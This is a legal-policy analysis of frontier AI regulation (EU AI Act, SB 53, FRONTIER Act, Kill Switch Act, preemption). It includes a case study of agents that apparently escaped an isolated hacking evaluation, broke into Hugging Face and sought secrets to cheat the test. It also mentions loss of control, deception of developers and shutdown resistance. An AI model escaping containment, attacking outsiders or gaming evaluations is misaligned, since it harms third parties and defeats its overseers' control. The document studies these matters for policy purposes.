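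Open models let small firms build products without paying a large developer, and they let outsiders look for faults. Publishing the weights and architecture also discloses much of what the documentation would contain. But users can train the safeguards out of a downloaded copy, and the developer can't recall it. The EU therefore gives the exemption only to models whose misuse should do limited damage. How well this works depends on whether officials notice capable open models trained below 10^25 operations.

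SB 53 has no open-source exemption. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for "modification, copying", which describes releasing the weights. A frontier developer must therefore publish a transparency report for an open model, as it would for a closed one. Incident reporting differs in practice because the deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident. A developer can monitor a model it runs on its own servers, but it may never learn of an incident involving a copy of weights it has published.

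The AI Kill Switch Act covers open models only partly, though it does not expressly exempt them. It applies only to operators that offer their technology through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and a downloadable file is not obviously similar to either. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, and a free download earns nothing directly. A company can't switch off copies on other people's computers, so a duty to keep the ability to shut down a covered system would amount to a ban on publishing its weights.

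### Military and national security use

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" limits this exemption. If a developer sells the same model to a defence ministry and to hospitals, the ministry's targeting system is exempt, but the developer still has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks because the model is also on the civilian market.

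In the United States, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude lawful federal activity, military or civilian, from what counts as catastrophic risk. SB 53, California's law, goes further and does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. If a Pentagon contract forbade the developer to tell anyone about an incident with a classified model, for example, the developer would not have to report it to the state. An agency and a company can therefore create an exemption by agreement, but only through terms that really conflict with the act. The act would still apply to the developer's other models.

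One reason to exempt military AI is that a government will not let a supplier publish the limits of its weapons. Another is that a company that had to choose between state law and a federal contract might refuse the contract. The EU also has a constitutional reason, since its treaties leave national security to the member states. But an armed force may use models for the very tasks that could kill many people, and a model can escape from a military network as well as from a commercial one. Secrecy is a reason to send reports to a security-cleared official instead of posting them on a public website, but not to withhold them from everyone outside the project.

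### Use inside the developer's own company

Companies often use a new model for months before they release it, sometimes to write code or help design the next model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* observes that the most capable models at any moment are running inside the laboratories.

The EU Act's duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on placing a model on the market. A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duties, states that these duties should not apply to a company's own model when it serves "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only sorts the company's expense claims fits this description. It is harder to say whether a model that wrote most of the training code for a public chatbot was "essential" to the chatbot. (China's generative AI rules have a comparable gap, since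 they leave out services not offered to the public.)

SB 53 comes closer to covering internal use. A large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The act does not define "extensively", and a framework that measured use by the number of employees would miss heavy use by a small group, such as 30 researchers using a model to run 10,000 agents. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risk from their models to the federal government, including risk from internal use.

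One argument for exempting unreleased models is that customers are not exposed to a model they can't buy. But the danger need not come through customers if the model itself can reach outside systems. Another argument is that reports about unreleased models could leak a company's plans to its rivals. Confidential reporting to the state, as in California, addresses this concern.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test

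In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents left the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models with reduced safeguards, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

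If the models were above the relevant compute thresholds, most of SB 53's triggers would still not be met, because no public account reports a death or injury, or damage of more than $1 billion. The remaining trigger covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

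The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer and the test measured hacking. The deception requirement is a bigger obstacle to a duty to report. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said the agents sought secret information to "cheat the evaluation". Cheating could have misled OpenAI about its models' abilities, but getting past a barrier does not necessarily deceive the person who built it, and deceiving Hugging Face would not count. The Attorney General would also have to show that the attack revealed a greater risk of a catastrophe, perhaps by arguing that an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed causes. Politico is probably right that SB 53 did not require disclosure, though that depends on how much the agents concealed from OpenAI.

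Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Without the injury requirement, loss of control alone would have been reportable, as it might have been under an earlier version.

The answer is more complicated under the EU rules. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Under the Act's definition, the answer depends on whether the intrusion seriously harmed property or exposed personal data in breach of fundamental-rights law. OpenAI could argue that the exemption for testing before release covers the unreleased model. That argument would be hard to make for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market, and CBS News reported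 that only one of the two models was unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI probably would not lose it on that ground, because it had planned an isolated test and the agents left the isolated environment.

The FRONTIER Act is the most likely of the four to require a report. Its summary lists "loss of control" as an incident whether or not it causes harm, and its exception for designed evaluations applies only to deception. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, whose author is not a lawyer, concludes that any model that breaks out of its test environment has escaped its developer's control, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report. But the essay also calls for Congress to define "loss of control", which suggests that this interpretation is uncertain.

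Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejects the label altogether. According to Common Dreams, she distinguishes autonomy from a faulty reward function in a system doing a task people gave it. In her view, OpenAI failed to contain its models, but the models had not rebelled. A court could accept this and still find a loss of control, because a system can be out of control without having aims of its own, like a car whose brakes fail. If "control" meant obedience to the assigned task, OpenAI would have a much better case for not reporting.

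### The AI Kill Switch Act's testing exclusion

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover the attack. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters probably did not have an attack that started this way in mind.

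The bill defines "red-teaming", an adversarial search for a system's flaws, as structured testing that simulates real-world conditions "in a controlled environment". Lieu could argue that the attack took place outside red-teaming because the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. Lieu's side would have a stronger argument based on the word "outside". The agents attacked real computers belonging to a company with no part in the test, so the attack was arguably outside the testing even if it began there.

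Broadband Breakfast interprets the rule about systems offered to others as limiting the bill to systems available to third parties, which would exclude OpenAI's unreleased model. The wording also supports a wider reading. The conditions about outside customers and revenue appear in the definition of a covered *entity*, while covered *technology* is any AI system whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. A company that qualifies because of an older product might therefore have duties for its unreleased systems too.

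Under the narrower reading, a company must have earned $500 million in the previous calendar year from the system that caused the incident. A system released in 2026 could therefore not qualify until 2027 at the earliest, so GPT-5.6 Sol might fall outside the bill in the year of its release, when it was least understood.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could resolve part of this, because the bill requires annual rules that update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology". The bill gives no such power over the definition of "covered incident", which contains the testing exclusion, so Congress would have to settle that part.

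Some exclusion is justified because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and companies might test less if each success led to a federal report. SB 53's exclusion is narrower and covers only the behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. Lawmakers could instead exclude conduct only while it stays within the test environment. Either approach would let researchers study a model that tries to resist shutdown, and the second would clearly require a report when agents attack an outsider.

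### Near misses and incidents a developer should have known about

A proposal from November 2026 would extend incident reporting to near misses and to incidents that a developer should have known about. The second change affects when the deadline starts. California's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. Suppose agents escape from tests 100 times a year at each of two companies. One company reviews all its records and finds 100 escapes, while the other reviews a random tenth and finds about ten. If escapes were reportable, the second company would file about a tenth as many reports and look safer.

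New York's "reasonable belief" rule would stop a company from ignoring the obvious implications of alarming records, but not from failing to keep records. A "should have known" rule covers both failures. A company can't report an event it doesn't know about, so in practice this rule would penalise poor monitoring. How strict the rule was would depend on how much monitoring a court expected of a careful developer, and a court that already knew about an accident might think the warning signs had been more obvious than they were.

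This would matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of its agents' escapes before the attack, according to CBS News. He also accuses the company of testing "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary" to protect the public, as AFP reported in the Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has asked California to require developers to monitor training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The word "could" would bring in some near misses, but a requirement to monitor for them would not by itself require developers to report them to the state.

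To cover near misses, legislators would have to decide which events are close enough to count. An AI agent may try a blocked internet connection thousands of times a day, and a regulator would learn little from a report of each attempt. Moran's bill already covers models that "attempt" to evade human oversight, whether or not they succeed, and leaves the Commerce Department to develop reporting thresholds with companies and researchers.

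Legislators would also have to decide whether to penalize a company that reports its own near miss. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, flying is very safe partly because people who report near misses promptly and voluntarily are almost never disciplined. Similar protection would make AI developers more willing to report, but it would have to exclude attacks that had already harmed somebody. Otherwise, a developer could avoid a penalty for the harm by reporting it promptly.

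## When duties start, what a breach costs and who can stop a model

A legislature can ease a duty without changing its wording. It can delay the starting date, set a fine too small to matter to a large company, or withhold the power to halt a model during a legal dispute. A provision can also expire. According to ML Strategies, the draft Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws for only three years.

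### The EU's staggered dates

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 113 of the original *EU AI Act* applied the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but delayed Article 101, which lets the European Commission fine providers for breaching them, until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

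A company that released a model in September 2025 therefore had duties from the first day, but the Commission could not fine it for another eleven months. The delay gave companies time to learn the rules, but a company that ignored them risked little beyond bad publicity unless it was still in breach when the fines began. South Korea has also suspended fines under its new act.

The 2027 deadline may matter more than the year without fines. The three models that CSIS counted above 10^26 operations all came out between February and July 2025. If their developers put them on the EU market by the end of July, they have two years to comply, whereas the developer of a comparable model released that September had to comply immediately. Few people are likely to be using the three models in August 2027, so the duties may never affect them much.

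### What the 2026 amendment delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main delay concerns "high-risk" AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment or for safety in regulated products. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants.
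- 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.
- 2 December 2026 instead of 2 August 2026 for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, if the system that generates it was already on the market.

The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models alone, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) points out.

According to the recitals, much of the delay is due to late technical standards, which tell companies how to build a system that complies. Without them, compliance cost more than the EU had expected. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards were available. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*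 (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) notes a drawback, which is that the duties will now start whether or not the standards are ready, but fixed dates also prevent a slow standards committee from postponing the law.

The delay will have effects after 2027 because another sixteen months of products can now qualify for an exception for systems already on sale. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the starting date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, while an identical tool first sold in January 2028 would have to comply at once. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Older general-purpose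 models have no such exception and must comply by August 2027 even if their developers never change them.

The amendment also gives relief to "small mid-cap" companies. These have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 employees, and either a turnover of no more than €150 million or a balance sheet of no more than €129 million. They may file simpler technical documents and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under official supervision. Their maximum fines also fall. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a small mid-cap, the lower figure now applies, so a company with a turnover of €150 million risks a fine of up to €4.5 million instead of €15 million.

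The European Union's recitals justify this relief on economic grounds, describing small mid-caps as faster-growing and more innovative than smaller firms but similarly burdened by paperwork. The largest frontier developers gain nothing from it. They also face a stronger AI Office, which can inspect premises and now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban includes general-purpose systems without adequate safeguards. Paul, Weiss calls the package "a modest delay and clarification", which is fair for makers of high-risk systems, but the law became slightly stricter for frontier developers.

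### A start that depends on a licence

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, would require large developers to have a framework and an auditor within a year of enactment. The very largest would need an independent verification organization, but the deadline for that is open-ended. It would fall a year after the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security first licensed an organization with capacity to take on the work.

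If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, frameworks would be due by 1 July 2028. The Under Secretary would have to issue the licensing rules by late December 2027, but the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If that licence came in June 2028, the largest developers could wait until June 2029 to hire a verifier, and if it never came, they would never have to hire one. Tying the duty to the first licence makes sense because companies can't hire a verifier before one exists, but the EU's legislators rejected this kind of open-ended start for high-risk systems. Congress could add a final date after which the Commerce Department would do the assessments itself.

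### Penalties for a company with $20 billion in revenue

The table shows the maximum penalties for an invented developer with annual revenue of $20 billion.

| Law or bill | Ceiling | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $600 million | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting 30 days | $1 million a day | $30 million | 0.15% |
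| Amended RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $3 million | 0.015% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $1 million | 0.005% |

The EU's ceiling is 600 times California's. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act would have to last 600 days to cost as much.

Earlier bills in both states would have allowed higher penalties. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present amounts. California's SB 1047 capped the fine for a first harmful violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. A developer that spent $500 million on that computing power would have risked a fine of up to $50 million, and the cap would have risen as training became more expensive.

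These comparisons depend on how officials count violations. SB 53 sets its maximum "per violation" without specifying whether a company that skips a weekly test for a year has committed one violation or 52. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. That works for a failure to publish a framework, which continues until the company publishes, but less well for a skipped test, because the company could argue that the breach ended on the day it released the model. The federal penalties would also apply to developers in the lowest tier, unlike SB 53's.

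Suppose the company could release a model two weeks early by skipping tests that its framework requires, and the model will add $2 billion a year to its sales. Two weeks of those sales are worth about $77 million. A $1 million fine wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to be caught. Under the EU's ceiling, skipping the tests would be worth the risk only if the company thought the chance of a maximum fine was below about 13% ($77 million divided by $600 million). But the Commission must set fines in proportion to the breach, and it would probably impose much less than the maximum for one set of skipped tests.

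### Reputation and court orders

Supporters of low fines can argue that a public finding of illegality would hurt an AI company more than the fine. The company would have to lose 3% of a year's sales for the damage to equal the EU's maximum fine, which is plausible if its customers include banks and hospitals that have their own regulators. But customers can react only to breaches they hear about, and they may stay anyway if the company has the best model. The threat of reputational damage is therefore least reliable as a deterrent when a company has got ahead by cutting corners.

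Court orders can do more, because a judge can punish continued disobedience with heavy sanctions. New York's act allows injunctions, while SB 53 does not. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General could seek an injunction, as could state attorneys general who had opted in to receive the federal reports. A federal suit would pause a state's suit over the same violations.

An injunction is most useful while a breach continues. A court can order a company to publish its framework, or to finish its tests before releasing a model. If the company has already released the model, the order won't take away the advantage of being first unless the judge also makes the company withdraw it. State fines for past breaches are low, and only a private negligence suit is likely to add to them, and then only if somebody has been hurt.

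### The ability to shut down and the authority to order it

SB 1047 would have required developers, before they started training a covered model, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". This meant stopping training and all copies under the developer's control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Their safety protocols would have had to describe when they would shut a model down, though the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order.

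SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement. The AI Kill Switch Act would bring it back at the federal level, and shutdown methods could include cutting off users' access, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Conversely, the FRONTIER Act would let the government order a developer to stop using a model, but would not expressly require the developer to build the means of doing so. The omission hardly matters for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but it could matter for thousands of agents that have copied themselves to other machines.

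In the EU, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Despite the mild wording, a provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover every frontier developer, including one with no revenue, and the Secretary could limit an order to particular users or purposes. It would work in stages:

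1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order before then.
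4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the current facts.

A developer that asked for a hearing on the tenth day might get its answer on the fortieth, which would leave the Secretary five days to issue a final order. The Secretary would have to lift an order early if the risk passed.

The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office stresses that the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order. But the Secretary also decides the outcome of the hearing or appoints the officer who conducts it. The developer first gets an independent judge when it challenges a final order in the federal district court in Washington, where it must show that the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Before a final order existed, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds.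 If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer could never bring an ordinary legal challenge.

If the $20 billion company earned half its revenue from the model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $1.2 billion in sales, twice the EU's maximum fine. The bill would bar the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order over substantially the same activity unless the facts were materially different.

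A company that defied an order would risk a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. That is less than the roughly $27 million a day the model brings in, so the penalty alone might not be enough. Wilful violation would also be a crime with a maximum of ten years in prison, and courts would have to order compliance even without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

The hardest word to apply is "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. If a model could help a terrorist build a weapon over the next three years, the risk is arguably present today, even though any deaths are far off. The Secretary could use that literal reading to act early. The developer could reply that it makes "imminent" redundant, since any risk that justifies concern already exists. A court would probably want some sign that harm was close, but the definition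 doesn't explicitly require one.

An order would also apply to modified versions of a suspended model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not evade the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

### Anthropic's draft and the June suspension

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could act to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it, according to Baker Botts. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from its developer's control, and that risk would have to meet the same casualty or damage thresholds as in SB 53.

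CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. It is weaker because the model would keep running until the judge ruled, and because the list of causes omits chemical and nuclear weapons, which the House bill includes. The delay could be short, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But the government would still have to explain a highly technical danger to a judge with no AI specialists on staff, perhaps using classified evidence.

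Anthropic has its own reasons to want a judge. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government used export controls. Access to two models stopped on 12 June, and Anthropic restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. A company in that position would want protection from political misuse of the power to stop models, even if it accepted that some should be stopped.

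Both texts would limit such improvised action. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The limit would apply only if that risk were a substantial part of the government's reason. An official who cited foreign access to American technology could still use export controls, and the company would have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext. Reuters reported that Senate negotiators were considering a third arrangement in September, in which the government could block a release and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

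### Review before release

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 tells agencies to develop a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance under this framework. A developer can therefore decline without breaking any law, though the export restrictions on Anthropic ten days later showed that the government had other means of pressure.

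The American AI Security Act would make review compulsory. Reps. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

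That last rule determines who suffers if the agency has too few staff. Suppose the NSA has two teams and each review takes 60 days, so it can complete about twelve reviews a year. If developers submit twenty new and modified models, about eight will reach the public without a finished review, and nothing ensures that these are the safest eight. Without the rule, those eight would wait in a queue, and a foreign rival could release first. Congress could keep the deadline and reduce the danger by letting the agency review the most capable models first.

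Earlier Senate bills set different defaults for releasing a model. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act of 2024 would have given a new office in the Commerce Department 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* (2024). The stricter Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have made release conditional on testing by the Department of Energy, with heavy daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

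Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was only an outline when its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, announced it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The outline has no legal force, and any deadlines, penalties or powers will depend on the wording of a bill.

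Review before release also comes too late for dangers that arise inside the company. At least one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased, so the NSA might not yet have seen it under Gottheimer's bill. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to it, because they cover development and internal use, but the Secretary would first have to learn what was happening.

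## Whether national law replaces stricter state law

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, can leave the public less protected, even if the federal law adds a safety duty. A preemption clause can set a floor, which is a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which bars stricter state rules. Even without such a clause, federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both.

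The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have given developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. California allows the same time, but New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The federal deadline would have covered the states that have none, whether or not it replaced stricter state law. If it had replaced stricter law, the 72-hour deadlines would have ended. A developer that sells its model nationwide already has to meet the strictest state's deadline, and officials in that state can warn the others. Replacing the state deadlines could therefore have delayed the first official warning by 12 days, even though most states would have gained a rule.

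A federal ceiling does not cause that harm where the federal rule is stricter than the state's. For example, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would improve on California's.

### The European ceiling

The EU AI Act mostly stops member states from setting stricter rules. The EU adopted it largely under its power to harmonise rules for the single market, and according to its first recital, it prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. A few exceptions let member states give workers more protection when employers use AI, and restrict remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places, more tightly than the Act does. Germany could therefore strengthen employees' rights against AI monitoring, but it probably could not require its own safety audit before a frontier model goes on sale.

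The EU treaties allow a narrow exception. A country that wants a new, stricter rule in a harmonised field must give the Commission new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment, and show that the problem is specific to that country. This exception is almost useless for frontier safety, because a model that can help build a biological weapon is dangerous in every country.

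The EU's bar on stricter national rules overrode very little, because member states had hardly any frontier AI safety laws in 2024. A federal bar on stricter state rules in the United States would override laws that three states have already passed.

### A ban with nothing in its place

The first serious American attempt to override state AI laws included no national safety duties. Hung (2026) traces it to Section 43201(c) of the original One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican budget bill of 2025, and considers how it would have affected local rules such as Portland's. The section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or otherwise regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but would have let them keep laws that made AI easier to use. Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July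 2025 to remove it.

The Senate vote against the moratorium is weaker evidence that senators oppose preemption than its margin suggests. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". A senator could reject that and still accept a federal law that overrides stricter state laws but imposes duties of its own.

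President Trump then tried to achieve part of the same result without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that the president has no authority to ban state AI regulation.

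The White House's legislative recommendations of 20 March 2026 asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to avoid "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a state law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission lacks the power to preempt state law.

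Federal pressure may have led states to weaken or drop AI legislation even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, while suits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were pending. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that HB 286, a frontier safety bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Either state might have acted the same way without federal pressure.

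### What counts as "development"

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would have combined federal duties with a limit on state law. Its findings describe AI development as "a matter of national economic significance and international competitiveness". For three years, it would have barred states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. States would have kept their general laws, common-law remedies such as negligence suits, and rules on activities at or after deployment.

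The federal safety rules applied only to frontier developers. But because the ban on state rules used the word "any", it covered every model, including a small one that a hospital had fine-tuned for its own patients.

California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, shows how hard the definition is to apply. A defender of the law could say that the duty arises when the developer offers the system to the public, which is deployment, and that posting a summary does not affect training. A developer could answer that the law applies only to those who train models and makes them keep records of how they do it. The sponsors sided with the developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists AB 2013 among the laws the draft would preempt, because it burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as large laboratories.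 The draft would not have given those smaller developers a federal disclosure duty in its place.

According to the same document, the draft would preempt part of SB 942, which requires large AI services to watermark generated images, audio and video. A company acts during development if it trains the model to embed the watermark, but after deployment if it stamps each image once the model has produced it. The federal replacement would have been a voluntary standard.

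Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court held that the sales ban did so in effect. Under this approach, a state could not keep a rule about training in force by writing it as a rule about sales.

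Suppose a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm in conversations with children. If a company can comply by placing a filter between the model and the user, the rule probably survives as a deployment rule. If filters fail and only retraining works, it looks more like a rule on development. The statute's validity could then depend on how well filters work at the time. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* reads the draft more narrowly and expects laws on companion bots and commercial chatbots to be unaffected. Bullock thinks many child-safety chatbot laws might or might not survive, but he is nearly certain that the draft would displace Texas's ban on developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Texas could still prosecute offenders under its general criminal law.

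Timing could also have left a gap in audits. The ban on state laws would have applied from enactment, making Illinois's audit requirement unenforceable immediately, while developers would have had up to a year to hire a federally licensed verifier. The verification section would have expired after three years, so the federal audits would have run for about two years.

### Three functions and no expiry

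When the sponsors turned the draft's safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act in July, they narrowed the preemption of state law and removed its time limit. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, general laws and their own purchasing rules. AB 2013 would probably remain in force too, since the training-data summary it requires has little to do with catastrophic risk.

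The word "new" could mean obligations that a state adopts after the federal act, which would leave SB 53 in force, or obligations beyond those in the federal act, which would displace it. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its summary that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, which supports the second reading. But a judge would start from the words of the act, and Congress could settle the question by replacing "new" with "additional".

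Section 9 caps state law only on transparency, auditing and reporting. Read literally, it would let a state impose a duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047 while forbidding the lighter duty to publish a safety plan. Developers would no doubt argue that a duty of care obstructed the federal scheme, and they might win. In Fiefia's Utah bill, section 9 would preempt the public safety plan and incident reports but not the child protection plan, and probably not the right for whistleblowers to sue.

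The gap between state and federal duties could also reappear. If section 9 took effect immediately, California could lose its power to enforce frameworks up to twelve months before the federal duty began. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

### The November revision

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a section-by-section outline of a revised bill that would change the federal standard from a ceiling to a floor, letting more protective state laws stand. The revised bill would also add a federal AI security office and corrective orders. Enforceable orders would strengthen the bill considerably, because the July text by default lets the largest developers ignore a verifier's advice. According to the Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues, the new version also expands incident reporting and requires disclosures and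 audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

If federal law is a floor, someone has to decide whether a state rule is stricter, which a ceiling makes unnecessary. Suppose federal law requires a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, and a state requires one within 24 hours but only if somebody is hurt. The state rule is faster when there are injuries but doesn't cover near misses. A court could keep both rules if it compared them provision by provision, but if it compared them as a whole, it would have to decide which protects people better. The comparison would be harder if a state made developers publish details that federal law lets them redact, because the disclosure might both inform the public and help an attacker. The revised bill could name the official or court that decides and the test to apply.

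The table applies the four proposals to five kinds of state law. The last column assumes that the revised bill keeps section 9's other limits.

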